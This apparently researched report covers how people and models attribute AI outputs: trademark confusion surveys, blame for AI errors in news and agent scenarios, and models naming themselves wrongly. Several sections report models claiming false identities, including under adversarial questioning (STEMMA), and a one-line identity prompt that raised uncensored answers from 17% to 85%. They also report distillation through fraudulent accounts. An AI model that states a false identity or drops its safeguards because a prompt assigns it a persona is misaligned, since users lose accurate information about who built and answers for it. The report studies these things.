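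OpenAI's side made two objections to Keegan's survey, according to an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The first was that Keegan did not show respondents OpenAI's name or logo, or mention ChatGPT, although buyers of an IO product would presumably see some of these. The second was that he surveyed the wrong people, since over 35% of respondents had household incomes below $50,000 and IYO's device costs about $1,000.

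Both objections have some merit. A familiar company name beside the product name could correct a wrong guess about who makes an IO device, but it could also worsen reverse confusion by teaching people to associate the sound "io" with OpenAI. Only a survey that included the company name could show which effect is larger, and OpenAI's side did not submit one.

The judge held this against them. She acknowledged that the income problem might be a methodological error, but said such flaws affect how much weight a survey deserves and are not grounds for excluding it. She saw no need to decide at this early stage whether the method was accurate. The evidence of actual confusion "slightly" favoured IYO, as it had before the survey existed. IYO won its injunction mainly on other factors, so the order is weak authority for the claim that 24% net confusion is enough.

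### Whose opinion counts

The dispute over the name "OpenAI" shows how much a survey result depends on who answers, although the argument there was about secondary meaning rather than confusion. Guy Ravine relied on an internal OpenAI survey that seemed to show low awareness of the brand in 2023. His lawyers argued in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc., 2025) that users did not associate the products with OpenAI.

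The judge at the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the survey because it included people who did not use OpenAI's products or had never heard of them, while the legal question was what consumers of those products thought. OpenAI's expert, the marketing professor Joel Steckel, reanalysed the answers of people who said they used a product such as ChatGPT, and found that 60% recognised OpenAI. The judge noted that courts generally regard anything over 50% as clearly sufficient to show secondary meaning, and have sometimes accepted 37%.

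Two such different findings can come from the same data. Suppose that 30% of the people in a survey use a product, and that 60% of those users recognise its maker but only 10% of the others do. The overall recognition rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%, so a lawyer could truthfully cite either 25% for everyone surveyed or 60% for users.

Steckel's survey dates from 2023, but the deciding date was November 2022, so his figure reflects months of later publicity for ChatGPT. In addition, 40% of users did not recognise the company behind a product they used. That did not block OpenAI's trademark, but it would matter to anyone who wanted users to know where to send a complaint.

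A confusion survey should usually sample the newcomer's likely buyers, because they may buy from the wrong company. In reverse confusion, it should sample the older company's likely buyers, which is why the incomes of Keegan's respondents mattered. With an AI agent, the people at risk of confusion may not be buyers. A survey of people who install shopping agents would miss a shopkeeper who receives an order from Hampr and believes it came from Hamper.

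### How sure are the confused?

A standard survey gives a guess of "same company" as much weight as an answer the respondent is certain of. Beebe, Steckel and colleagues at New York University tested how much this matters by rerunning or imitating surveys from real disputes and asking respondents how sure they were.

The researchers tested the Squirt format with two flavoured vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, whose bottles both show a pair of lips. Of the 102 people who answered the ordinary question, 24.5% said that one company made both, which is enough confusion for many courts. The researchers then asked how certain people were, with four options: just guessing, somewhat likely, very likely and definitely. Only 15.7% of the whole group thought "same company" was very likely or definite, and only 2% chose definite. A second group of 99 answered on a single seven-point scale, and the share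 fell similarly, from 35.4% who leaned towards "same company" to 19.2% who were fairly sure of it.

The drop was much larger in the Eveready format. In an earlier dispute, the makers of Budweiser opposed a wine called Winebud, and their expert reported 24% confusion. Beebe and colleagues put similar questions to 1,034 wine buyers, of whom 183, or 17.7%, named the brewer or one of its beers. But 81 of the 183 said they were just guessing, and another 64 thought their answer was only somewhat likely to be correct. That left 38 people, or 3.7% of the sample, who were confident in their wrong answer.

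When people are unsure, their answers may also vary from one survey to the next. When the researchers repeated a survey on whether "Pretzel Crisps" is a brand or a generic term, 27% of people called it a brand, compared with 55% in the original. But the two surveys nearly agreed on easier terms such as "Sun Chips" and "macadamia nuts". The researchers suspect that weakly held beliefs caused the gap, though they could not prove it. If they are right, the 95% interval around a survey result is too narrow, because it accounts only for chance in who is sampled.

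Beebe and colleagues want courts to count only people who choose one of the top two levels of certainty. They think that people seldom act on weak beliefs, and that a disclaimer might clear up weak confusion without a ban on the name. In their view, current practice favours plaintiffs because plaintiffs usually carry the burden of proof and submit only the surveys that help them.

The idea of asking respondents how certain they are predates the survey formats it is used to criticise. In the first survey submitted to an American court in a trademark dispute, Coca-Cola's expert tested whether people mistook "Chero-Cola" for "Coca-Cola", and 28% did. He also asked how certain they were, and 81.8% of those who made the mistake were "absolutely certain". A certainty question can therefore help a plaintiff with a strong case.

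Swann lists three existing defences against guessing: an instruction not to guess, an explicit "don't know" option, and a control group that filters out the remaining guesses. The control group is the most important. Beebe and colleagues tested what a certainty question adds by comparing answers with and without it, but they did not use a control group. Their figures of 17.7% and 3.7% are therefore total shares, not net confusion.

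A control group only partly addresses this criticism. Subtracting its results removes people who would have said "Budweiser" about any new wine, but not someone who thinks of Budweiser only because of the syllable "bud" and admits to guessing, since that person would not have made the same guess with a different name. Whether such a person counts as confused is a legal question that subtraction can't settle.

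There is also a reason to count respondents who are unsure. People can't be certain who makes a wine they have never seen, so an honest person will report doubt in a survey but may still pick up the bottle. Weak beliefs are more likely to affect what people do when a mistake seems minor. Ines might install a free shopping agent because its name vaguely reminds her of Hamper, and only later give it her card details. It is best to report the net figure twice, once for everyone and once for those who are fairly sure.

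### A survey for AI outputs

The design below is this report's own proposal. It adapts the Eveready survey format to an AI output, where people can identify one layer correctly but not another.

Suppose that Hamper, Marlow's shopping agent that runs on Heron 3, has become well known, and another bank introduces a rival called Hampr that runs on a different model. The survey would recruit adults who have used a shopping agent in the past three months or expect to use one in the next three.

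Each person sees a phone screen on which the agent reports a finished order, with every logo and line of small print that a real customer would see. A computer randomly assigns people to two groups of 400. The test group sees an agent called Hampr, and the control group sees the same screen with the name changed to Trolley, which suits a shopping agent equally well but does not resemble Hamper. With groups of this size, the 95% interval extends at most 6.9 percentage points either side of the net figure.

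Respondents answer three open questions, each with an instruction to say so if they do not know. The question about the model comes last because its wording reveals that another company may be involved.

| Layer | Question | Answer that counts as confusion | Difficulty in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product brand | Which company makes or puts out this shopping assistant? | Hamper or its maker | "Hamper" may be a misspelling of "Hampr" |
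| Operator | Which company or organisation, if any, offers this assistant to its customers? | Marlow | "My bank" may or may not mean Marlow |
| Model | Which AI model, if any, does this assistant run on? | Heron 3 or Heron Labs | People may give a chatbot's name in place of a model's |

After each answer, people give their reasons and rate their certainty on the four-level scale that Beebe and colleagues used. They then say what else the company they named puts out. This is the old Eveready question, used for its original purpose of separating people who merely repeat the label from those who have another company in mind. If someone types "Hamper" and adds that the company also makes a recipe app that only Hamper's maker sells, they have probably made a real mistake.

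Two people code the survey answers independently, without knowing which group each answer came from. They follow rules written before the survey starts and sort the answers into five categories: the true source, the source that would indicate confusion, another named source, an answer too vague to place, and "don't know". A third person settles disagreements, and the published results include how often the first two agreed.

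Coders may use a respondent's reasons to interpret an unclear name, but not to overturn a clear answer. The Squirt case shows how much overturning clear answers can change the result. By Swann's account, 13% of shoppers in Phoenix said one company made both drinks, and the court raised this to roughly 25% by adding people who said "different companies" but gave reasons that sounded confused.

Researchers calculate net confusion separately for each layer, first for all respondents and then for only those who rated their answer very likely or definitely correct. The main analysis keeps "don't know" answers in the total, because dropping them would make confusion look more common than it is. If net confusion were 25% for the product and 2% for the model, Hamper's maker would have evidence of confusion about its brand, but Heron Labs would have little evidence that people wrongly credited it.

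A low figure for Heron 3 would be hard to interpret, though, because it could mean either that people know the model is not involved or that few have heard of it. A follow-up question with a list of models could distinguish these explanations, but it would have to come at the end because the list would suggest names to respondents.

The survey would measure beliefs after one look at a screen. It could not show whether people would install Hampr, pay it or blame the wrong company when an order failed. It also could not show which model had produced an output. The figures would go out of date as the names became more or less well known.

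## Whom users credit and blame for an output

After the wrong order, Ines might believe that Hamper bought the twelve boxes of candles, that her bank should refund her, and that the shop was careless to send them without asking. These are separate beliefs about who produced an output, who should be held responsible for it, and whom to trust less afterwards. Surveys often combine them, although a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

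Much of the evidence comes from news, where an AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers a question and cites a newspaper or broadcaster. The answer comes from the assistant and the company that runs it, although journalists would call the cited outlet the source.

### Blaming the news outlet for an AI's mistake

In October 2025 the BBC published a survey of 2,000 UK adults, carried out with the polling company Ipsos. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) quotes most of the results below. The last figure comes from the foreword to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

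| Belief measured | Statement | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|---|
| Who should answer | AI providers should ensure that AI answers are accurate | 36% |
| Who should answer | Government or regulators should set and enforce the rules | 31% |
| Who should answer | News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even if AI summarising caused the error | 23% |
| Who should answer | The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news ("instinctively agree") | 35% |
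| Whom to trust less | I would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors | 42% |

The 23% and 35% figures both concern the outlet's responsibility. The first three shares add up to 90%, so respondents may have had to choose one party, whereas those who agreed with the fourth statement could also blame the AI company. If so, about a third of people put some responsibility on the outlet, and about a quarter consider it the most responsible party.

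The table doesn't show who people think made the mistake. Some people who hold the BBC responsible may believe that it wrote the false sentence. Others may know that the assistant made the error but think that the BBC should police the use of its name. The 23% seem to be in the second group, because their statement gives AI summarising as the cause. A clearer label on the answer would correct people who think the BBC wrote the sentence, but it wouldn't change the minds of those who already know that the assistant did.

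The wording of a question also affects the answers. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* reports on another survey of 2,000 UK adults, conducted for the BBC in April and May 2025. In it, 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, twice the 31% in the table. The same people still held media brands directly responsible.

The 42% figure is people's prediction about themselves. In practice, they might forget the error or never notice it. A better test would add a control group that saw the same flawed summary without the outlet's name, then compare how much each group trusts the outlet.

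### How a false citation moves the blame

The BBC and the EBU also audited how well assistants cite the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. DW (2025) reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

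Gemini accounts for much of the 31% average. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. The category also includes answers that cite nothing, so the share that put a false claim under an outlet's name must be lower than 31%. The broadcasters asked each assistant to use their material where possible, which probably made their names appear more often than in ordinary use. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result because their reputations were at stake.

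Individual cases show how readers could be misled. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page contained no such description. Gemini presented a joke from a Radio France comedy segment as fact and linked it to a video from The Telegraph. A Canadian reviewer noticed that an answer about Vladimir Putin named five of his children without a citation but cited CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, further down, so a reader could easily think the names came from CBC too. The publishers suing Cohere allege that a model made up whole articles under their names.

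A false citation harms an outlet only if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. They see a claim next to the outlet's name and assume the outlet published it, as they could with a careful human writer's footnote. Opening the link could correct the mistake, but some links lead to paywalls or to pages that never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed an invented link to its site would think it had quietly deleted an article.

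If the reader later learns that the claim is false, she has to decide who got it wrong. Let *q* be how often she thinks the outlet publishes errors, and *m* how often she thinks the assistant distorts what it reads. If both rarely happen at once, the chance that the outlet is at fault is, in her view, roughly

*q* / (*q* + *m*)

If a reader thinks that the outlet and the assistant each go wrong 2% of the time, she will put the chance that the outlet is at fault at one half. If she thinks that the assistant distorts 20% of what it reads, the chance falls to about 9%. The more she trusts the assistant, the more she will blame the outlet. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. The 2% and 20% error rates are only illustrations, and no experiment seems to have tested whether readers reason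 in this way.

The name of the outlet an assistant cites may also affect how far people believe the assistant. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Over 90% of people trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the outlet it cited, compared with around 25% if they neither trusted nor distrusted the outlet and around 10% if they completely distrusted it. This result suits AOP because publishers want payment from AI companies. It is also a correlation, and people who trust most things would trust both the outlet and the answer. But if the outlet's name has even some effect, people are more likely to believe an assistant that cites a respected outlet, whether or not the citation is accurate.

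Neither the audit nor the BBC's survey of blame appears to have been repeated. In the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters said they were looking for ways to repeat the audit regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures. AI companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants, so the error rates may well be lower now. In 2025, the share of the BBC's own test answers with any significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its first study and the audit. Meanwhile, more people see such answers. In *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that 38% of people across nine countries had used generative AI to get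 information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier.

### Recognising the model or company behind a text

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people can tell which company's model wrote a text. The closest evidence is the survey from the "OpenAI" dispute, in which 40% of users did not recognise the company behind the product. Someone who sees only a paragraph, with no product name, has even less information for identifying the company.

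Researchers have mostly asked whether people can tell a machine's work from a human's. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 230 people read ten poems without being told who wrote them. Human poets wrote five, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the style of known poets. Participants rated each poem's quality before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it, so the guess could not influence the rating. The paper concludes that people who love a piece of AI art tend to think a human made it.

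People may make a similar mistake about companies, crediting a good answer to an AI brand they already admire and blaming a bad one on a brand they dislike, even when a different company's AI produced it. This is a guess, since participants in the poetry experiment could only answer "human" or "AI".

### Labels on identical text

No study appears to have shown human readers the same text under different companies' names, which is the test needed to find out whether a brand name changes their judgment. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) came close with an experiment in which people bid money for texts by Gemini, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT. The researchers considered brand effects so strong that they replaced the models' names with the letters A to D, and no second group saw the names. The bids therefore measure the value of the text without the brand.

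Several experiments have tested how the labels "human" and "AI" affect people's judgments of a text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between literary passages by humans and by AI. They picked the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were swapped, a difference of 13.7 percentage points for the same writing. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated pieces of advice. Advice labelled as AI-written scored 3.08 for emotional empathy and advice labelled as human-written scored 3.41, a small gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

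A label stating a model's origin may matter less. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that whether people believed a model was American or Chinese did not change how far it shifted their opinions in conversations on political and non-political topics. Because the participants held conversations, they did not all read the same text. The study also measured persuasion, and a model can persuade someone who doesn't credit it with good work.

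*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) is the only experiment here that swapped AI companies' names, and its judges were AI models. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged one another's writing under true and false labels. Claude's text scored about 60% under its own name but 18.48% when the label said Gemini. Human readers would probably react less to the labels. *The human-authorship halo* tested 13 AI models as well as people, and swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times the human figure.

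Brand names also include tiers such as "pro" and "mini". *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me* (2026) argues that these labels could work like a placebo, where people who choose the "mini" model expect a worse answer and then perceive one. If that is right, a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model under a "pro" label would receive fewer complaints than the drop in quality warrants.

### Blame when an agent acts

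Researchers know more about agents that cause harm, although almost all of the evidence comes from invented stories. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies with people in the UK and the US. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

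| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The user asks for money, a language model plans the hack and a separate tool carries it out | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

People mainly blamed whoever decided to do the harmful thing. Ines asked for one box of candles, so this pattern suggests people would blame her less than Hamper. The last row is the most relevant to identifying a source because it divides the AI into layers. People blamed the tool that carried out the theft more than the model that planned it, and they blamed the user much less than when the story described the AI as a single system. Mentioning Heron 3 and Hamper separately in an account of the candle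 order might therefore lead people to excuse Ines, even if she had typed the wrong quantity.

Adding the company that developed the AI had a similar effect. Participants rated the developer as a major cause of the theft and rated the user lower, but their rating of the AI hardly changed. In both versions of that story, the developer had either ignored the results of its security tests or skipped the tests, so the study can't show how people would judge a careful developer.

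Blaming an AI system creates a legal problem, because it cannot be sued or pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame when the AI is excluded. They recruited 199 people in the US as mock jurors and taught them what counts as legal fault. Each juror read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offers the system). The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

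Of the 190 jurors who passed an attention check in both stories, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. This is less blame than in Carro and Lagnado's studies, partly because the jurors had to divide a fixed total and had learned a legal test. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the AI that deleted the data, because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", but put no separate blame on the AI's supplier, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

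Three other jurors began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript and then moved the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

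P167 moved all of the AI's fault to the deployer. P099 kept the other parties in the same proportions and scaled them up to 100%. If *a* is the AI's original share and *s* is another party's, scaling gives that party

100*s* / (100 − *a*)

so the victim's 10% becomes 100 × 10/85, or about 12%. P033 went further, and more than doubled the victim's share while reducing the deployer's.

How often blame leaks from the AI to the victim or user depends on which of these answers counts as normal. If the deployer should take on all of the AI's blame, as an employer does for an employee's mistakes, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI (73%). If scaling is acceptable, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors changed their minds, since P099 did not alter anyone's relative fault. But the higher figure matters to a victim, who may lose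 compensation either way.

These jurors were judging who should answer for the harm, and they already knew from the stories who had produced it. A real victim might not know, and might never have heard of the company at fault.

The experiments also don't measure how people divide blame among the companies behind an AI system, which is the division that matters most in the candle case. Nguyen and colleagues treat the deployer and the developer of the underlying model as one party because the two can settle their shares by contract. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also combines them, asking people to rank the user, the AI system, and its "developer or deployer" by responsibility. Carro and Lagnado included a developer but no separate operator. No experiment appears to have asked people to divide the blame among a bank such as Marlow, the maker of Hamper,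 and Heron Labs.

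## What models say about their own identity

If Ines, a customer, asks the agent Hamper which model it runs on, she will probably get a fluent, definite reply. But the reply is weak evidence of the source, which in this section means the model or the company that developed it. A language model answers questions about itself the same way it answers any others, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. It has no built-in identifier to look up. Whether "Heron 3" is the likely answer depends on the text the model learned from, any later training, and the instructions it received before Ines's question.

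### Where false answers come from

Models first learn from large collections of public text, which now include many conversations with other AI systems. For some time after ChatGPT's release, most text about AI assistants concerned ChatGPT, so new assistants tended to call themselves ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case involving Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and it gave a user who asked for technical details a link to OpenAI's website. iFlytek blamed OpenAI links in the training data. GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3, perhaps because it learned from text written before it existed.

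Whether a model misidentifies itself can depend on the language of the question. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a test of 190 models in eight languages, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. One Claude reply in Chinese named Qwen, a model from Alibaba. A likely reason is that Chinese text about AI assistants mentions Qwen more often than English text does.

A developer can also deliberately train a model on another model's answers, which is called *distillation*. If those answers include "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" and nobody removes the sentence, the new model may learn to repeat it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 replied to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude,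 according to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a test of 102 models.

Developers can correct a model's mistakes about its own identity with fine-tuning, a later round of training on chosen examples. When Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same sentence naming iFlytek. But fine-tuning may not carry over to languages or phrasings that the examples leave out.

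The last influence is the *system prompt*, instructions that the operator places before the conversation and users normally cannot see. The chat websites of several major models appear to state the model's name there, according to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). When a programmer connects to the same model directly, the model may not be told its name. A system prompt can also give a model a false name. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports an experiment in which researchers gave seven models a one-line instruction assigning them another identity. In 29 of 38 combinations, the model accepted the false identity at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when told that it was Kimi, claimed to be Kimi in all ten runs.

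### The first systematic study

Li and colleagues collected questions about identity from the internet and used a language model to rewrite them in other forms and languages. They put the 77 questions to 27 models. Another language model sorted the answers into six kinds of error, about the model's name, its creator, its affiliations, its abilities, its description of itself, and the links it gave. These categories cover more than false statements about the source, since even a vague self-description could count as an error. Seven models (25.93%) made at least one error. The most common error, naming the wrong creator, made up 63.13% of the total.

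The researchers also surveyed 208 users about which tasks they would still use a model for after it made various errors. The total number of tasks fell by 36.4% when the model gave a wrong name for itself and by 40.6% when it linked to another company's service. By comparison, the total fell by 13.7% when the model said that 3.11 was greater than 3.8, and by 28.3% when it gave inconsistent answers. About half of the respondents said identity confusion made them disappointed in the developer, and 30% thought the model might have plagiarised another.

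These are people's predictions of how they would react to hypothetical errors. Oddly, the number willing to use a model for entertainment rose from 65 to 72 after it gave a wrong name. Li and colleagues suggest that users might find the mistake amusing. Or people may have answered the repeated question carelessly, which would make some of the declines unreliable too.

### Why the rates differ so much

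The share of models that "show identity confusion" depends heavily on how many questions researchers ask. If a model gives a wrong name with probability *p* each time, and its answers are independent, the chance of at least one wrong name in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

*Who do LLMs self-identify as* collected 320 answers per model to short questions such as "Who are you?". About 60% of models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. A model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of giving at least one wrong name in five answers, a 54% chance in 77 and a 96% chance in 320. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers, so a minority of models must account for most of them.

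*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, the only kind of error it counted. This is close to the 2024 figure, but the two studies used different models, questions and definitions of an error, so comparing them reveals little about whether the problem has changed. Five of the eleven named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. StepFun's model Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the researchers phrased the question.

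Asking a model again who developed it does not reliably help. Six of the eleven models never named the right developer in repeated attempts. Three corrected themselves when challenged with details of the service the researchers were using to reach them.

### Answers under pressure

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with indirect questions about their identity. If a model avoided the question, an AI interviewer asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. Another AI then compared the model's answers with the facts. Each model had ten conversations per question, with twelve questions for models that could process images and nine for those that could not.

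Krishna and Jain's main measure, the "attack success rate", is the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a false identity. It ranged from 0% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. Including hedged claims and those made in role-play raises the MiniMax figure to 96%. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Results for individual questions show how much the wording matters. One question comes from a user who has forgotten which model they are using and wants its name so they can manage their subscription. Another asks what a museum label would say about the model's developer in 50 years, and a third is written in formal logic.

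| Model | Subscription | Museum label | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite (ByteDance) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| MiMo-v2.5 (Xiaomi) | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (Alibaba) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Direct false claims in ten conversations*

The subscription question is the closest to ordinary use, and a wrong answer would send a customer to the wrong company. Seed and MiMo answered it wrongly every time, although neither made a direct false claim in reply to the museum question. A user who asked ten times and kept getting the same wrong answer could mistake the consistency for reliability.

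The rates also change quickly between versions. Across all the questions, Kimi's fell from 61% for K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74% for 3.5-Plus to 14% for 3.6-Plus. Better fine-tuning is a plausible reason, but Krishna and Jain did not confirm it. They also found that the AI judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones. The combined rate avoids that problem but also counts answers given as fiction. When asked which company a film detective would accuse of making the model, Qwen3.5-Plus named a wrong one in all ten conversations, but never as a direct claim.

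Asking a model whether it wrote a given text is no more dependable. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models were poor at recognising their own writing and tended to attribute text to the GPT and Claude families.

### Personas chosen by the operator

The maker of Hamper, a product built on the model Heron 3, may instruct the model to call itself Hamper. "I'm Hamper" is then true of the product, although the model has a different name. Hamper is a *persona*, a name and character that the operator has chosen for the model. In identity confusion, by contrast, the model gives a false answer that nobody intended. A user can't always tell the two apart, because "I'm Claude" could come from either training data or a hidden instruction.

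The company hosting a model can add its own instructions too. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* checked for these by sending very short messages and measuring how much text the model received. Of 238 models available through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, 58 had added text at every host. This text may have nothing to do with identity, but it can also supply a name or hide one.

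A persona misleads when it gives a false answer to a sincere question about the model or its maker. Suppose a user, Ines, is talking to Hamper, a persona that runs on Heron 3. If Hamper replies "I can't say which model I run on", Ines has less information but no false belief. If it denies using Heron 3 when she asks which companies receive her data, she may make a decision based on a lie. A persona that claims to be a real rival, such as Claude, also benefits from trust that another company has earned. A company can lawfully keep its supplier's name private, but operators should not instruct an agent to deny using that supplier.

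*Some models don't identify with their official name* cautions against treating every mismatch as confusion, because the same character might run on different models. This caution is reasonable when the question is about the character, but Ines needs to know which company to contact.

Assigning a model an identity can also change its answers on other subjects. In the experiment *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics sensitive in China. The figure rose to 85% when an instruction identified the model as Claude.

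### What a wrong name shows about copying

Some researchers treat a model giving the wrong name for itself as evidence of distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes a test that looks for these errors as "potential indicators". A wrong name is a reason to investigate, but it can't prove copying, because training on public text can produce the same error. For example, Claude calling itself Qwen in a Chinese reply doesn't show that Anthropic copied Qwen.

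A model that keeps giving the same wrong name is better evidence of a specific influence than one that gives many different wrong names. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name in *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, it was Claude about 95–100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen names, which looks more like guessing. Even a consistent wrong name doesn't show whether the developer deliberately collected Claude's answers or picked them up from public text.

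The dispute over Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows why other evidence is needed. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In the persona experiment, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs on July 17 but in none of 40 runs three days later, possibly because Moonshot had corrected the service. A correction would not change how Moonshot originally trained the model, so the name's disappearance is not evidence against distillation.

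K3's writing also differed from Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its replies to test questions, compared with 11% for K3. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 could produce exact version labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never gave for themselves. K3 presumably learned these labels from something other than Claude's ordinary answers, such as usage logs or public code.

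Li and colleagues took a different approach and compared the models' writing. They measured how often each model used different parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. If *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* are two models' frequencies for part of speech *i*, the distance between the models is

*d* = √( Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>i</sub>*)² )

Two versions of GPT-2 were close together, at 0.9. The models with identity confusion had clearly different profiles, and Li and colleagues concluded that the identities these models claimed were made up and that the models were not copies. The different profiles are reasonable evidence against simple repackaging of another company's model, but much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model can be trained on another's answers and still use nouns and verbs at different rates. The measure is also unstable, since models from different companies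 looked similar on some test questions and different on others.

### What a wrong name shows about substitution

Customers sometimes ask a model for its name because they suspect the provider has switched models. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool selected Claude Opus 4.5, but the reply named Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The user asked whether Antigravity had switched models and how anyone could check.

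A model's answer about its own identity is not enough to establish which model it is, because genuine models also give wrong names. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names about as often through Anthropic's own service as through Amazon's. It did so more often through Google's, and the test did not establish why.

How much a wrong name should increase suspicion depends on the ratio

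(chance of a wrong name from a substitute) / (chance of a wrong name from the genuine model)

If the substitute model gives a wrong name 8% of the time and the genuine model does so 1% of the time, a wrong name multiplies the odds of substitution by eight. If both models do so 8% of the time, as might happen in another language, a wrong name gives the customer no evidence of substitution.

APIYI's *Claude identity confusion*, a help page from a company that sells access to models, uses Li and colleagues' results to reassure customers that a model can give the wrong name for itself without being fake. This is correct, but a dishonest seller could offer the same reassurance. A correct name is even less informative, because a provider that has switched models can add a one-line instruction telling the substitute what to call itself.

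Information outside a model's answer can be more useful than what the model says about itself. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* reports that a developer discovered Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 by noticing the label "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in data returned by Cursor's service. Software had attached that label, so it did not depend on the model's answer. Providers can also change such labels, so a customer who suspects that a provider has switched models needs to test how the model behaves.

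## Identifying a model from its outputs

A customer who can't trust the name a model gives can still study its outputs for signs of which model the service runs. Models differ in their word choice, how they refuse requests and which tools they tend to use, and these patterns are harder to fake than a name.

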